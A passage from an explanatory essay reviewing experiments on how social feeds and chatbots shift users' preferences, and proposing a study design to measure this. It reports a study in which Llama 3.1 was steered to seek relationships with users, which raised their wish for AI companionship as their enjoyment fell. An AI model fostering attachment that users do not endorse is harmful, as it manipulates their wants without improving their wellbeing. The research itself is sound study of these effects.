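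Researchers have also deliberately used feeds to change people. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to rearrange what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 American election. Five new ranking methods promoted content such as posts that both Republicans and Democrats were likely to find valuable. Together, they reduced an index of political hostility by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. That is a tiny effect on any one person, although the gap has grown by only about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades.

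The new feeds had no detectable effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for political violence. Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. So someone who values reduced hostility would prefer the new feeds, while a company that went by user experience would prefer the old ones. The final survey was taken while the extension was still running, so it doesn't show whether the reduction in hostility would have lasted after the extension was removed. The extension also couldn't change what people saw on their phones, and Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform used such a method itself.

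Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, run with their owner, Meta, removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, or put the feed back in chronological order. None found an effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation could apply to the chronological feed experiment, which also switched off an algorithm that people had already been using.

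### Wanting a chatbot and liking it

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something (getting pleasure from it) from wanting it (being driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but Parfit's drug is an imaginary case of wanting something without liking it at all. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for a mild version of this in chatbot users.

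Researchers trained a pattern of numbers that they could add to or subtract from the internal activity of a language model, Llama 3.1. Adding the pattern made the model seek a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, sharing confidences and claiming to have had experiences. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths of the pattern, and the participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

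In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging than before and the colder ones more engaging. But at the end of the month, those who had used the relationship-seeking versions rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher than those who had used the colder ones. Talking about emotional subjects instead of politics also raised this rating, by 7.5 points.

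This is one of the few results about a want. The researchers asked people how likely they were to seek out AI companionship, from "I will never do this" to "I will certainly do this", and had also asked them before the trial. The answers measure intentions, which people don't always act on. A single session had no detectable effect a month later in a separate study of 1,506 people, which compared those who had talked to warm and cold versions. Nobody followed up with people in the four-week trial after they stopped, so we don't know how long the new want lasted.

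The evidence that wanting rises as liking falls is weaker. Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by how strongly people agreed that they felt sad their conversations were finished for the week. Agreement rose mostly in the final week, when the conversations were about to end for good. A person who had enjoyed the study moderately all along might have agreed more strongly then.

In total, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. That figure alone is weak evidence, because about a quarter would show this pattern if both trends were independent noise. Comparing randomly assigned groups gives better evidence. About one additional person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and about one for every 11 among those who also discussed emotional subjects.

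After four weeks, the warm versions had made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing, although they briefly improved people's mood after each conversation. A company that judged its system by how well it satisfied the growing demand for companionship could therefore report a gain without a detectable improvement in any of those four outcomes. If it relied on first impressions, it would also overestimate how much people would keep enjoying the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues asked participants whether they thought their intentions had changed, but participants could notice a change without endorsing it.

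Other work on companion chatbots found less. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games for three weeks. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on the 183 participants' loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the trial could easily have missed one the size of the effect on X. But the result about habits is a useful warning that a growing want for a chatbot may have nothing to do with its being an AI, since people come to want many things they do every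 day.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences even when it is not* (2026) measured which kind of support participants preferred by having them choose, after a short conversation, whom they would like to talk to next. Preferences also shifted among those who had received AI support without choosing it. According to the paper, this shift may reflect only what was fresh in their minds, because they chose immediately after the conversation. Some may also have chosen strategically, hoping to get the opposite of what they asked for.

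### People who join and leave

Each of these trials follows a fixed group of people, so it measures within-person change but not change of composition. The researchers check whether people dropping out could have biased the result, but for the resulting-population score, their leaving may be part of the result.

The closest measure is how much people used X. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 82% of those moved to the algorithmic feed used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. If the people who cut back mostly hold different views from those who didn't, the mix of views among active users will change too. To check this, researchers would have to break down the usage figures by what people wanted before the experiment.

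Randomly assigning individuals also can't show whom a system attracts, because newcomers aren't in the trial when it begins. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign whole places, for example by releasing one version of an app in some cities and another version elsewhere. Replacement over generations is even harder to study. The decline of conditional cooperators in Ao and Wu's model would take far longer than any of these trials lasted, and nobody has measured it.

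### What a study would have to record

The four largest studies each contain some of what a designer would need to compute both scores.

| | Asked the main questions before and after | Asked again after use had ended | Measured wellbeing | Included newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Partisanship, but not policy views | No | Yes | No |
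| Stray and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | Yes | Only after a single session | Yes | No |

Even a study with "yes" in every column would not measure how people would rate, by their original preferences, what each system later gives them, which the existing-user score requires. For example, asking a woman in January and again in June how much she likes documentaries shows whether her taste has changed, but not how she would have rated her June feed by her January preferences.

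To compare systems S and T before release, researchers could list everyone the existing service reaches and have each person try a sample of both systems and rate them. They would repeat this a week later to see how much the ratings vary on their own. They would then release S in some cities and T in others, assigned at random, and record what each person received, including those who left for a rival service. From the early ratings, they could estimate how each person would originally have judged what they received, which gives the existing-user score. Everyone there at the end, including newcomers, would rate what they were getting, which gives the resulting-population score.

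Some of the difference between the two sets of ratings would come from changed beliefs. To separate these from changed preferences, the researchers could give a random half of the participants a careful fact-check before the final ratings. Any change that remained after the fact-check would more likely be a real change in what people want. The researchers would also need some measure that doesn't come from preferences, such as health or mood, to put the ratings of different types on one scale. They would have to ask people beforehand whether they would mind becoming someone with different tastes, and afterwards whether they were glad they had. A last round of questions some months after people stopped using the system would show how much of the change lasted.

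Even if researchers could assign individuals, such a study would need about 10,000 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of two percentage points in the share who prefer short clips. It would need more if they had to assign whole cities. Few universities could afford that, but a company with millions of users could do it easily, and at least one has already worked with outside researchers on a smaller version. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* includes a month-long experiment, run in collaboration with OpenAI, on how daily conversations with an AI change people's preferences.
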